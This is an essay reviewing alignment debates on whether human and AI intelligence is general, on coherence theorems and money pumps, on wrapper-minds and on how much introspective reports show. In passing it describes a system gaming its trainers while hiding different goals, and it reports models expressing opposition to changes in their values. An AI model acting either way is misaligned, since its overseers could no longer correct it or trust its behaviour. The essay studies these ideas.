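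Hassabis defended human generality on much the same theoretical grounds as Ruthenis, but he counted current AI models as general in that sense too. If he is right, AI has already crossed the threshold that Ruthenis placed in the future. cfoster0 raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that even the neural networks of 1995 might have been past it.

### Language, culture and accumulated knowledge

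If no special mechanism separates humans from other animals, something else has to explain why only humans do physics. According to cfoster0, a sudden change could have occurred in the architecture of the mind, the algorithms it runs, or the content those algorithms learn. Ruthenis chose the architecture. cfoster0 thinks that humans and many other animals have similar architectures and algorithms, and that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate content. This accumulation was gradual, so on this view humans crossed no sharp threshold.

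Ruthenis replied that language and culture require general intelligence. On this view, a mind gains nothing from building abstract concepts unless its planner can use them, and a general planner is of little use without new concepts to plan with. Ruthenis therefore thought that "animals lack language and culture" and "animals lack language, culture and general intelligence" amount to the same explanation. cfoster0 saw no support for this mutual dependence, since other animals get plenty of use from memory and flexible learning without language. cfoster0 preferred the simpler explanation, that animals lack language and culture.

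The noughts and crosses example can't settle the matter, because it starts with somebody explaining the rules. An animal would fail at that point even if it had a perfectly general planner. cfoster0's theory has to explain why so few species developed culture. A third participant would have expected many more species to have something like early human culture if nothing else were needed, and suggested that some initial mental ability set off a cycle in which genes and culture changed together. Another proposed that the difference was hands suited to using tools.

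When cfoster0 suggested that many animals might have the general algorithm and simply run it on less impressive content, Ruthenis was willing to grant this because weak general intelligence is very hard to tell apart from sophisticated instincts. But if animals may already have the algorithm, their failure to do physics is not evidence that the algorithm sets humans apart.

Ruthenis also argued that without general intelligence, nobody could be "smarter", only better at various specialized abilities, and it would be odd that humans seem to have all the abilities that animals have. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers a model in which this is less odd. In the model, social, spatial and scientific intelligence are separate and each scored from 0 to 100, so one being might score 0, 42 and 98. Drawing on a comment by Wei Dai about evolution, the post notes that a being with a very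 low score on any scale would lose out to a more balanced one. The survivors would then look like all-rounders, even though their three abilities were separate. The post still treats general intelligence as possible and as the most worrying prospect.

Jacob Cannell made a similar case for culture in December 2023, when Ruthenis published a second essay. Cannell set out two explanations of what makes human intellect unique. The first is that people acquire mental programs through language, and that these programs could develop only once brains had grown large enough. The second is that humans have a new piece of brain architecture, a "core of generality" that other animals lack. Cannell favoured the first and thought Ruthenis favoured the second.

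Ruthenis answered that both mattered, and that the exact mixture made comparatively little difference. Developers already train AI systems on human culture, so Ruthenis argued that when someone finds the missing piece of architecture, the resulting AI will be able to skip hundreds of years of cultural evolution, making the jump even sharper. This argument assumes that a piece is missing, which Cannell disputed. Cannell also associated Ruthenis with the theory that brains consist largely of specialized, evolved modules. Ruthenis rejected that theory and agreed that brains learn most of their algorithms from scratch.

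### The Jenga tower and the missing psychology

The critic who complained that Ruthenis's first essay wasn't based on anything called it a Jenga tower made of Jenga towers, because it relied on posts that relied on other posts. The critic argued that one faulty piece would bring down the tower, so even if each piece were 90% certain, a tower with more than ten would probably fall. The chance that ten independent pieces are all sound is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

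Ruthenis replied that many features of the model were only "one storey tall". That may be true of the model as a whole, but each step in the argument for generality depends on earlier ones. Another participant fairly objected that the critic had not said which assumptions were fragile. The most obvious candidate is the assumption that people can model any mathematical object, because the conclusion that human intelligence has no qualitative limits depends directly on it.

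The exchange gave Ruthenis the idea of supporting such arguments with published psychology. Ruthenis had thought of it only minutes earlier and had kept no list of sources, but planned to look for papers "at some point" and perhaps offer a bounty for them. A collection of such papers doesn't seem to have appeared. No later post that links back to the essay has a title that suggests one, and the December essay describes how people behave without naming any experiments.

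Such a collection might not have helped much in the form Ruthenis proposed. It was meant to gather papers demonstrating features of the model, and such a search tends to miss papers that contradict it. Ruthenis also suggested citing surveys in which people say they want to make consistent decisions, but those would still be introspective reports, only from more people. None of the suggestions addressed whether there are things people can't understand.

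### How the December essay uses introspection

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, posted on 15 December 2023, Ruthenis argued that reassuring findings about language models are little evidence about AI with human-like general intelligence. Ruthenis doubted that the models had such intelligence, partly because accounts of how they work don't match how human thinking "feels from the inside".

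The remark about feelings takes up part of one sentence, and most of the essay relies on things other people can observe. Humans are very good at steering the world towards their goals, and those with higher general ability (the g factor) tend to be better at it. Humans also plot against and deceive each other, adopt strange ideologies that don't match their basic instincts, and have fought bitterly over tiny differences in doctrine. Ruthenis infers from this that a more capable mind with slightly different values could be extremely dangerous. Historians could check most of these facts, and the inference doesn't depend on the remark about feelings.

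Ruthenis may still rely on introspection elsewhere in the essay. He contrasts a human, who plots "deep within their minds" and searches for actions that serve a goal, with an AI that responds to each situation almost by reflex. The history of conspiracies shows that people plot, but not whether they do it with one general search process or with a large collection of learned responses. To claim that humans don't plot with such a collection, Ruthenis needs evidence about how they think, and the only such evidence the essay mentions is the feeling of thinking.

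Alex Turner replied that one could generalize from humans in other ways, such as from their tendency to care about each other. Ruthenis considered that a weaker generalization, but later suggested that the two sides had about the same amount of evidence. Ruthenis was generalizing from humans and the critics from language models, and either might turn out to be the wrong class of systems.

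## The felt wish for consistency and the case for coherent goals

Ruthenis thinks that people have a drive to make consistent decisions, and that a capable AI will have it too. In the discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis treated the claim about people as common sense. People don't want to swing back and forth between careers or possible spouses. They want to work out what they want and then act on it for years. Even those who expect to change their minds plan for it by saving money and keeping their options open.

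The critic who had called the essay a Jenga tower agreed only in part. People struggle so much to be consistent that the critic doubted evolution had selected strongly for it, and suggested that the ideal might have spread through culture because it was useful. Someone who prefers pizza to hot dogs, the critic added, won't always choose pizza just to keep their food preferences in order. Ruthenis replied "Roughly agree, yeah", apparently to this part of the comment. The pizza example is weak, since a person can consistently prefer variety, but the point about culture is serious. If people learn the ideal from each other, an AI trained on human writing may learn it too, while one trained on something else may not.

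People also feel the wish for consistency more in some areas than in others. Richard Ngo, who expects minds to replace many narrow values with a few broad ones, observed in *Value systematization* that people rarely feel the urge to do this with their taste in food. He warned against generalizing too much from human morality, where the urge is stronger, and thought AI systems might systematize their values much less than humans do.

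Ruthenis's other evidence is that people sometimes overrule their urges. Someone with a phobia can go to exposure therapy, and a kind person can come to endorse a killing after thinking about it in a detached, utilitarian way. Ruthenis infers that an AI trained to feel protective of humans might reason its way out of that feeling. Therapists can confirm that phobias fade, so this evidence is partly public. But a patient who overcomes a fear of flying may want to visit a sister more than they want to avoid planes, and may still have as many separate wishes as before.

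### Merging many values into one

Ruthenis had earlier described how the merging might work in *Value Formation*, which begins with the question of how people make sense of the jumble of urges they find when they look inwards. In this model, training first gives an agent many heuristics, each of which tends to produce a particular result. Later the agent acquires general-purpose search. The search process has no direct access to what the heuristics are for, so it infers their purposes from when they act and what follows. It then looks for a further result that several of them contribute to.

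For example, a man who grew up rich and vain may love expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that what he values is status. He will now happily trade them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

Some values are harder to combine. A taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma may serve no common purpose, so the agent keeps both. If two values conflict, the stronger may suppress the weaker, or the agent may break one of them down into the wants behind it. For example, a smoker who worries about their health might realize that they smoke to relax and to feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

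Ruthenis thinks a capable agent would go to this trouble because an agent with conflicting motives keeps undoing its own work and consulting a long list of separate rules is slow. A general principle is also more useful in unfamiliar surroundings. A person who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences could make moral judgements in an alien civilization, while someone who knew only the customs of one village would not know how to.

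But the result depends on the order of events. Someone who lives where spiders are rare, and enjoys reading about them, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere full of spiders and find them frightening, they may suppress the fear or decide to like spiders from a distance. If they had met real spiders first, they might have concluded only that spiders are neat but frightening. People can also stop the process partway, which is how Ruthenis explains those who keep firm moral rules at the cost of some consistency. So even in this model, a capable mind can resist the pull towards a single goal.

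Ruthenis suspects that people do this merging consciously, and the examples rely on readers recognizing it. The vain man may have discovered what he wanted all along, or he may have invented a theory that happens to cover his tastes, and either would feel like insight. An observer could check whether a real man enjoyed the yacht as much as the cars, but the man in the example is imaginary.

### Axioms and money pumps

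A more formal argument for coherence doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. It holds that agents with incoherent preferences will lose things they value.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The axioms concern lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, including gambles with a certain result:

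- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when both gambles otherwise give C. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
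- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Suppose someone has intransitive preferences: they prefer coffee to tea, juice to coffee and tea to juice. They have a cup of tea, and a trader charges 10p for each swap. They pay for coffee, then for juice, then for tea, because each time the new drink is worth over 10p more to them than the one they have. After three trades they have their tea back and are 30p poorer. Ten rounds of this "money pump" cost them £3.

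The pump fails if they know about all three offers and look ahead. They can see that accepting juice will lead them back to tea, which they like less than coffee, so they make the first trade, refuse the second, and keep the coffee, having paid 10p for something they wanted. Philosophers have designed other series of offers that exploit people who plan ahead, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms with such offers.

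### Thornley's objection

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

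Money pumps link incoherence to losses only with extra assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, just as they would prefer the larger of two piles of cash that differed by a dollar. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a "preferential gap", and their preferences are incomplete.

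Suppose this person has the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving them a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that they can prevent this with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar, and they wouldn't mind, since they don't prefer the egg to the album.

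The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would cause a problem only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left C, which the agent likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

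Gustafsson assumes that the options an agent has already turned down don't affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley replies that AI safety is concerned with how advanced systems will actually behave, and that a system could easily take its past choices into account.

Several commenters disliked the title because the theorems exist and clearly bear on coherence. One preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem proves that any agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Thornley replied that such theorems exist but that the argument for expected-utility maximizers still fails. Another complaint was that hardly anyone believes every advanced AI must satisfy the axioms perfectly, since it might violate one in a case that never comes up. But Thornley was attacking the weaker claim that an agent will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation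 if it doesn't maximize expected utility.

A commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. A year later, Thornley proposed one in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024). The idea is to train an AI to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that it won't give anything up to influence when people shut it down.

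Wentworth and David Lorell gave a stronger reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They modeled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which any member can veto a change. Suppose two opportunities are equally likely. One would give the first member 10 units of value and take one unit from the second, and the other would do the reverse. The member who stands to lose would veto either one. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever arises, each can expect to gain 4.5 units. The agent therefore has a reason to complete its preferences, at least if it expects such opportunities and can keep the agreement.

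That is an incentive whose strength depends on what the agent stands to lose. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent but will probably face some pressure to become so.

Coherence also means little until someone specifies what the preferences are about. The person who keeps buying drinks might simply enjoy trading. Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever the agent in fact does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputed his conclusion that coherence arguments therefore imply nothing about goals. One way to make the arguments informative is to restrict what the agent can care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth,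 2024) assumes a world without chance and an agent that cares only about the world's state at one final time. The agent is then incoherent if it finishes with tea when it could have had coffee but, from another starting point, finishes with coffee when it could have had tea, because no strict ranking of final states fits both results.

### Whether goals have to stay fixed

An agent can have coherent preferences today and different coherent preferences tomorrow. In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, written in June 2022, nostalgebraist complained that people discussing whether AI will have consistent preferences took it for granted that those preferences never change. They assumed that an AI would be what nostalgebraist later called a wrapper-mind, with a goal that nothing inside it could alter. Such an AI would rely on its abilities to get things done, since wanting paperclips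 doesn't make a machine able to win at chess.

Humans became far more capable than other apes without this structure. Their goals change, often with their approval, whereas a wrapper-mind would try to prevent any change to its goal. Human abilities can also serve many different goals. In the later post on wrapper-minds, nostalgebraist gave the example of a child who loves spaceships at eight, studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and prefers theoretical physics at thirty. Biographies would provide many real cases. But nostalgebraist also reported having no fixed goal in charge of all this reasoning and planning, and that report is as much an appeal to introspection as anything in Ruthenis.

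Ruthenis agrees that humans aren't wrapper-minds. In Ruthenis's view, they can act like one for a while if they want something badly enough, such as a first million dollars, but they also value being changeable. Ruthenis bases the case for wrapper-minds in AI on training instead. If a system trains in sufficiently varied situations, any collection of heuristics will sometimes fail to earn the reward, and any competing goal will sometimes waste resources. Correcting these failures should push the system towards pursuing one goal at the expense of everything else. Ruthenis accepts that the process may stop halfway, as it did in humans, or produce the wrong goal.

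Critics answered that a bundle of narrower motives could also do well in every training situation and would then receive no further corrections. A clever system might also work out what its trainers reward and act accordingly while having different goals. Training on more varied situations makes both harder, but no developer can include every situation a system will meet.

In a comment on nostalgebraist's later post, Vladimir Nesov agreed that human values don't have the wrapper form, but expected that humans or human-like AIs would do well to eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe. The standard reason for building them is efficiency. Turner asked why consistent decisions would require a wrapper-mind, and said that as far as he could tell nobody had observed a trained system with one goal active in every context. Pope thought that maximizing expected utility on behalf of a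 human would look like a negotiated settlement among all their values, not the pursuit of a single narrow one.

A changeable goal doesn't guarantee safety either. Donald Hobson imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on maximizes staples.

### How consistently people choose

Economists can measure consistency without asking anyone how choosing feels. For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues (2014) had 1,182 Dutch adults make 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided a budget between two accounts whose prices varied, and each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out.

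Suppose a participant has 100 tokens, and points cost one token in the red account and two in the blue. They buy 20 red points and 40 blue. In another round the prices are reversed, and they buy 40 red and 20 blue. In each round they could have bought the other combination for only 80 tokens, so their choices imply that they prefer each combination to the other. No utility function that values extra points fits both choices. The contradiction would disappear if the budgets were just over a fifth smaller, so the participant scores 0.8. Someone whose choices contain no contradictions scores 1.

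The average score was about 0.88, well above that of simulated participants who chose at random. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth. This fits the idea that inconsistency costs people money, although people who are good with numbers might do better in the experiment and with their savings.

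A high score is fairly easy to reach, since a participant who put everything on red in all 25 rounds would score 1. The experiment also covered only one kind of choice over a short period, so it provides little evidence about whether a person's values merge over decades.

Shopping comes closer to a real money pump. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum used food purchases to calculate how much money a trader could have extracted from households. They found many inconsistencies, but most were small. If that is typical, the threat of exploitation puts only mild pressure on people to become more consistent.

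Other experiments bear on the critic's suggestion that consistency comes from culture. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), found that 11-year-olds chose between snacks about as consistently as university students, while seven-year-olds were less consistent. Children might learn this consistency or develop it as they mature. But Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) found that capuchin monkeys who bought food with tokens also responded sensibly to changes in price. Basic consistency in purchases therefore seems to need neither human culture nor the fully general mechanism that Ruthenis believes only humans have, though consistency about careers and moral principles may need one or both.

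### Measuring consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues looked for coherent preferences in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then assigned each outcome a utility, with some random variation, and checked how well these utilities predicted the answers.

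The predictions were better for more capable models, and cycles like the one with tea, coffee and juice became rarer. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the average utilities of their outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. More capable models expressed more opposition to changes in their values, as one would expect of a system moving toward a fixed goal.

The result depends heavily on the method, which required the models to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked A would appear indifferent. It might instead have a preferential gap, or might not have considered the outcomes at all. Thornley had already warned that being forced to choose doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the answers change.

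In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences shifted with small changes in presentation. They also found that the results of the forced-choice comparisons of human lives in different countries changed markedly when the model could give a neutral answer.

Presentation can't easily explain why the models' answers form a more orderly ranking as the models improve. But a model could also produce such a ranking by learning which outcomes people generally consider better. A more capable model would learn this more accurately and answer more consistently, even if nothing made its own goals more coherent. The models also had nothing at stake in their answers, whereas the Dutch participants' choices affected how much money they received.

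## What a report of one's own reasoning can show

Suppose Ana finds a home for her aunt's piano and says she did it by starting from the tightest constraint and splitting the job into parts. An alignment researcher might conclude from her remark that advanced AI will plan the same way. That conclusion requires four inferences, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Inference | What it needs |
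|---|---|
| Ana's reasoning seemed to go this way, so it did | Ana noticed the steps as they happened and remembers them |
| Ana reasons this way, so other people do too | People solve this kind of problem in similar ways |
| People reason this way, so one goal-neutral mechanism does the work | Other mechanisms would have led to different reports |
| People have this mechanism, so trained AI systems will have it | Whatever produced it in people is also at work in training |

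Critics mostly attack the inference about Ana or the one about AI. The two inferences in between get less attention, but the argument also needs them. Even if Ana is right about how she planned, and AI turns out to be very like people, a collection of separate planners could have produced everything she noticed.

The inference to AI could hold because any planner has to break difficult tasks into parts, or because language models learn to do this from human text. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about tasks and training, which Ana can't get by observing herself.

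### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people describe their own reasoning correctly. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon complained that their colleagues condemned very different kinds of report under the name "introspection". In their model, short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to, and the person can say these aloud as they come up. People can't report a step that never reaches short-term memory, and will guess if asked about it.

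Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) gives the example of multiplying 24 by 36 without paper. Someone thinking aloud might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener can check these words against the steps of the multiplication. Four sixes are 24, so the 2 carries. Four threes are 12, and the 2 makes fourteen, so four 36s are 144. Twenty 36s are 720, and the total is 864. Someone who had used a shortcut, subtracting 36 from 25 × 36, would have said "nine hundred" and carried nothing. If asked a week later, though, both people might say they used the method they learned at school.

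People who recall that four sixes are 24 can't say how they got the answer, because it comes straight from long-term memory. Practice also makes longer processes faster and removes their intermediate steps from short-term memory, so people can say little about the kinds of thinking they have practised most.

How much a report shows also depends on the question that prompted it. If a researcher asks people whether they used subgoals, a "yes" is weak evidence, since they could say it without remembering anything. Naming a particular subgoal is better evidence, and mentioning one unprompted while working is better still. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to describe how one ought to do them. Ericsson and Simon thought that people sometimes invent reasons for their choices because they are asked about things they never attended to.

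Explaining one's thinking also changes it. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who have to explain their thinking as they work tend to adopt more orderly strategies, because these are easier to communicate.

While planning, Ana might have muttered "stairs... Saturday... Tom has a van... would the church want it?" The next week, she might tell a friend that she identified two constraints and divided the problem accordingly. Both could be sincere. The muttering is good evidence that the stairs came to mind before the van, but the two constraints and the division of the problem appear only in the explanation. Narrated examples in alignment writing, such as Wentworth's grocery trip, are also explanations, written to illustrate a theory of planning.

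Recordings of people planning show a less orderly process. In the 1970s, researchers at the RAND Corporation asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands. The planners often changed approach when they noticed an opportunity, and they moved back and forth between the overall plan and small details. They were certainly planning, but they did not start with the tightest constraint and work steadily down to the looser ones.

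### Whether talking changes the thinking

Thinking aloud would be of little use as evidence of how people reason if it altered their reasoning. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked as they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did (the correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

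In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), Kit Double and Damian Birney accept this result but describe an exception. Older adults who thought aloud while taking Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults gained nothing, and the older adults did no better on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Nobody knows why, but the exception is awkward for arguments about general-purpose search, because Raven's test requires people to work out unfamiliar problems much more than multiplication does.

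The 94 studies also measured how well people performed, which doesn't show whether they described their thinking correctly. Someone could multiply as well aloud as in silence but leave half the steps out of their description. A better check on accuracy is whether people's words help to predict what they do. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to find a formal model of how each participant chose between risky options. Adding think-aloud transcripts improved predictions of choices that had not been used in the search for a model. For 69.4% of participants, it also led to a different type of model, with the shift mostly from models that compare the options explicitly to ones that combine each option's features into an overall value.

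This is good evidence that people's reports contain information about their reasoning that their choices alone do not reveal. But these reports were made during the task and concerned a small, well-defined decision. Stories about planning a week or choosing a career have neither advantage.

### The General Problem Solver

Simon had relied on such reports long before he defended them. In the 1950s, he and Allen Newell recorded students thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. They used these records to develop the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw. In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explains that to account for how someone solved a problem, they required themselves to write a program that solved it too, preferably by the same steps. This standard is much stricter than asking whether a description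 of thinking feels familiar to readers.

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, chose an important difference, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. It then applied the operation and compared again. If it couldn't apply the operation yet, it set a subgoal of making that possible.

One of the logic problems was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the left and should be on the right. The table's rule for a difference in order swaps the two sides of an "and", which produces "(if not P then Q) and R". The bracket now contains "if... then" where the goal has "or". The table's rule for that difference turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then completes the problem.

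By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to 11 kinds of task, including integration in calculus and the puzzle of ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries. Within each task, the program could be given different goals.

The table was the weak point, because somebody had to write a new one for each kind of task. Ohlsson points out that Newell and Simon couldn't say people learn the table from experience, since they wanted to explain how people solve problems they have no experience of. Wentworth would answer that people produce their own guidance with general methods such as relaxation. GPS could do something similar by ignoring some details of a logic problem, such as whether a formula contained "and" or "or", and using the solution to the simpler problem as a plan. But its programmers chose which details it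 could ignore, and Leon Lang thought Wentworth had left that choice unexplained.

GPS also described many people's problem-solving poorly. In 1974, the psychologist James Greeno found that people solve the river-crossing puzzle in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS would use. People also solve the same puzzle in different ways. One of Ohlsson's puzzles describes a tower of six coloured blocks in five sentences and asks which block is directly below the blue one. Some people picture the whole tower and read off the answer, while others rule out colours until only red is left. Both methods give the same answer, so a researcher could tell them apart only from people's reports and the timing of their steps.

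Ohlsson concludes that there is no general problem-solving strategy to find. Newell and others later looked for generality in the "cognitive architecture", the memory and processing machinery that runs whatever strategies a person has learned. If they were right, people do have something general, but it differs from the search process Wentworth hopes to retarget. A researcher couldn't give the architecture a new goal by editing one place, any more than they could change what every program on a computer does by editing its processor. The process claim has held up better, since Ohlsson still regards heuristic search as central to what psychologists know about unfamiliar problems, though he calls the theory seriously incomplete.

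If people differ this much, one person's report is a poor guide to the rest, however careful the analysis. Ohlsson once needed 46 pages to analyse a four-minute recording, but automatic transcription has since made large collections practical. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people working on 30 everyday problems. Only 507, or 38%, ended in a correct answer. The narrated examples in alignment essays nearly always end in a plan that works, so they leave out much of how people plan.

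### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that Newell and Simon had misunderstood their own records. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he discussed a chess player who remarked that an opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through ways to exploit this. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that it resembled a computer's search, but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. He thought people "zero in" on what matters because they grasp the position as a whole, which no list of heuristics captures.

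Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a keen chess player, drew on their own experience of learning skills in *Mind over Machine* (1986), where they wrote that beginners follow rules while experts simply see what to do. They also tried a test that didn't depend on anyone's account of their own experience. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

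Kaplan can't have been doing much deliberate calculation about chess, so the game shows that strong play at that speed doesn't need it. It doesn't show whether he was searching unconsciously. In Ericsson and Simon's model, a player who had automated a search would have no more to report than one who had recognized a good move. The Dreyfus brothers' sense that experts just see what to do therefore fits both unconscious search and recognition.

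Experts also report more when they have more time. Ericsson and Simon describe studies in which chess experts thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position, and say that experts in many fields mention planning, evaluation and reasoning. In a comment under Wentworth's post on search, Lang recalled an interview in which Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, said he searches some positions almost exhaustively and finds it tiring. Lang was relying on memory, but the account is plausible. If he remembered correctly, even one of the best players in history sometimes does what Wentworth said people mostly avoid, though at other times Carlsen presumably sees the move at once. Lang took the exhaustive search to be one of many search processes Carlsen uses.

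### How much a feeling of unity is worth

Many people feel that they use a single faculty for all their planning, whether for a holiday or a chess attack. This feeling supports the single-mechanism claim only to the extent that planning would feel different if the claim were false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% probability to people having one planning mechanism and 50% to their having a bundle of heuristics. They think planning would have a 90% chance of feeling unified if there were one mechanism, and an 80% chance if there were a bundle. They then notice that their own planning feels unified. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting probability by the matching chance of that feeling, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for one mechanism and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a bundle. The new probability of one mechanism is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, which is three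 percentage points higher than before.

An estimate as high as 80% that a bundle of heuristics would seem like a single train of thought is reasonable if Ericsson and Simon are right about short-term memory. In their account, people notice a thought only when it enters short-term memory, which has room for only a few thoughts at a time. Ten heuristics taking turns would therefore seem like one train of thought. Someone who put the estimate at 30% would end up 75% confident in a single mechanism, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how a bundle's thinking would seem from the inside. Introspection can't settle that question, because people don't know whether their own minds are bundles.

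Asking more people adds little evidence if their reports aren't independent. People have similar brains and learn similar ways of talking about their minds, so if a bundle feels unified to one person, it probably feels unified to others too. If people report unity 90% of the time when the mind is unified and 80% of the time when it is a bundle, ten independent reports of unity would raise the probability that it is unified from 50% to about 76%. Ten reports from people with similar minds would probably raise it very little more than one report would.

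With the same numbers, a report that planning does *not* feel unified would be stronger evidence. The probability of such a report is 10% if planning uses one mechanism and 20% if it uses a bundle of them, so the report would lower the probability of one mechanism from 50% to 33%.

### When introspective reports disagree

In *Social agency*, an essay written in January 2023 and posted in 2026, Elias Schmied reports spending months trying to observe, through introspection, impulses that looked like long-term planning. Schmied found only simple patterns of behaviour set off by whatever was in mind at the time, and concluded that planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from each other.

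Schmied's main example comes from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain. Byrnes describes a plan to order a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, well in advance, and explains it as the brain planning with its world model. Schmied also enjoys cake but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and suspects that Byrnes has merely learned to associate wanting food with ordering it early. On this account, Byrnes vividly imagines only the eating, and has picked up from elsewhere the story that a cake arrives a week after it is ordered.

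This doesn't settle how Byrnes planned. Schmied may plan less about cake. The habits Schmied noticed could also be the visible results of a planner whose steps never reach short-term memory, and someone who looks for habits for months will probably get better at finding them. Anyone who took these possibilities seriously would choose a figure higher than the invented 33%.

Schmied also has an argument that doesn't rely on introspection. If the cake comes a week after the order, the brain has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and Schmied thinks people mostly don't solve it, because culture has already selected habits that work. That is plausible for choosing a university or founding a company, but less convincing for the cake, since a person who remembers placing the order can connect it to the delivery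 without trial and error. Schmied does accept that people can imagine a dream job and work backwards to a plan, and that they have very general heuristics for their immediate surroundings.

Schmied's account also leads to a different view of AI. In a passage added in 2026, Schmied says that language models now pursue coherent goals and break coding tasks into parts because they imitate human planning, with further training reinforcing the patterns that work. Developers can give feedback on this planning directly, so Schmied is somewhat less worried about inner misalignment, while Ruthenis, who also begins with introspection, is much more worried.

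Some people cite introspection as a reason for optimism about AI's motives as well as its planning. According to the preference fulfillment hypothesis, people have an inborn drive to satisfy other people's preferences. One commenter wrote that introspection and experience with language models suggested it wouldn't be so hard to make an AI that cares about others. Another reader worried that complicated brain circuitry might make kindness feel simple. The first commenter replied that kindness seems complicated only to people who haven't introspected hard enough.

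A third participant suggested testing this by writing the caring down as code, and sketched a program in which a language model tells a story, regularly asks every character whether they want to undo the latest event, and undoes it if anyone says yes. But the sketch leaves the language model to work out what each character wants, and doesn't explain why a system that knew this would care. A participant with 25 years in cognitive psychology and neuroscience also thought introspection was powerful and underused, but doubted that it could show where people's motivations come from.

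## Shard theory's objections and its own use of human experience

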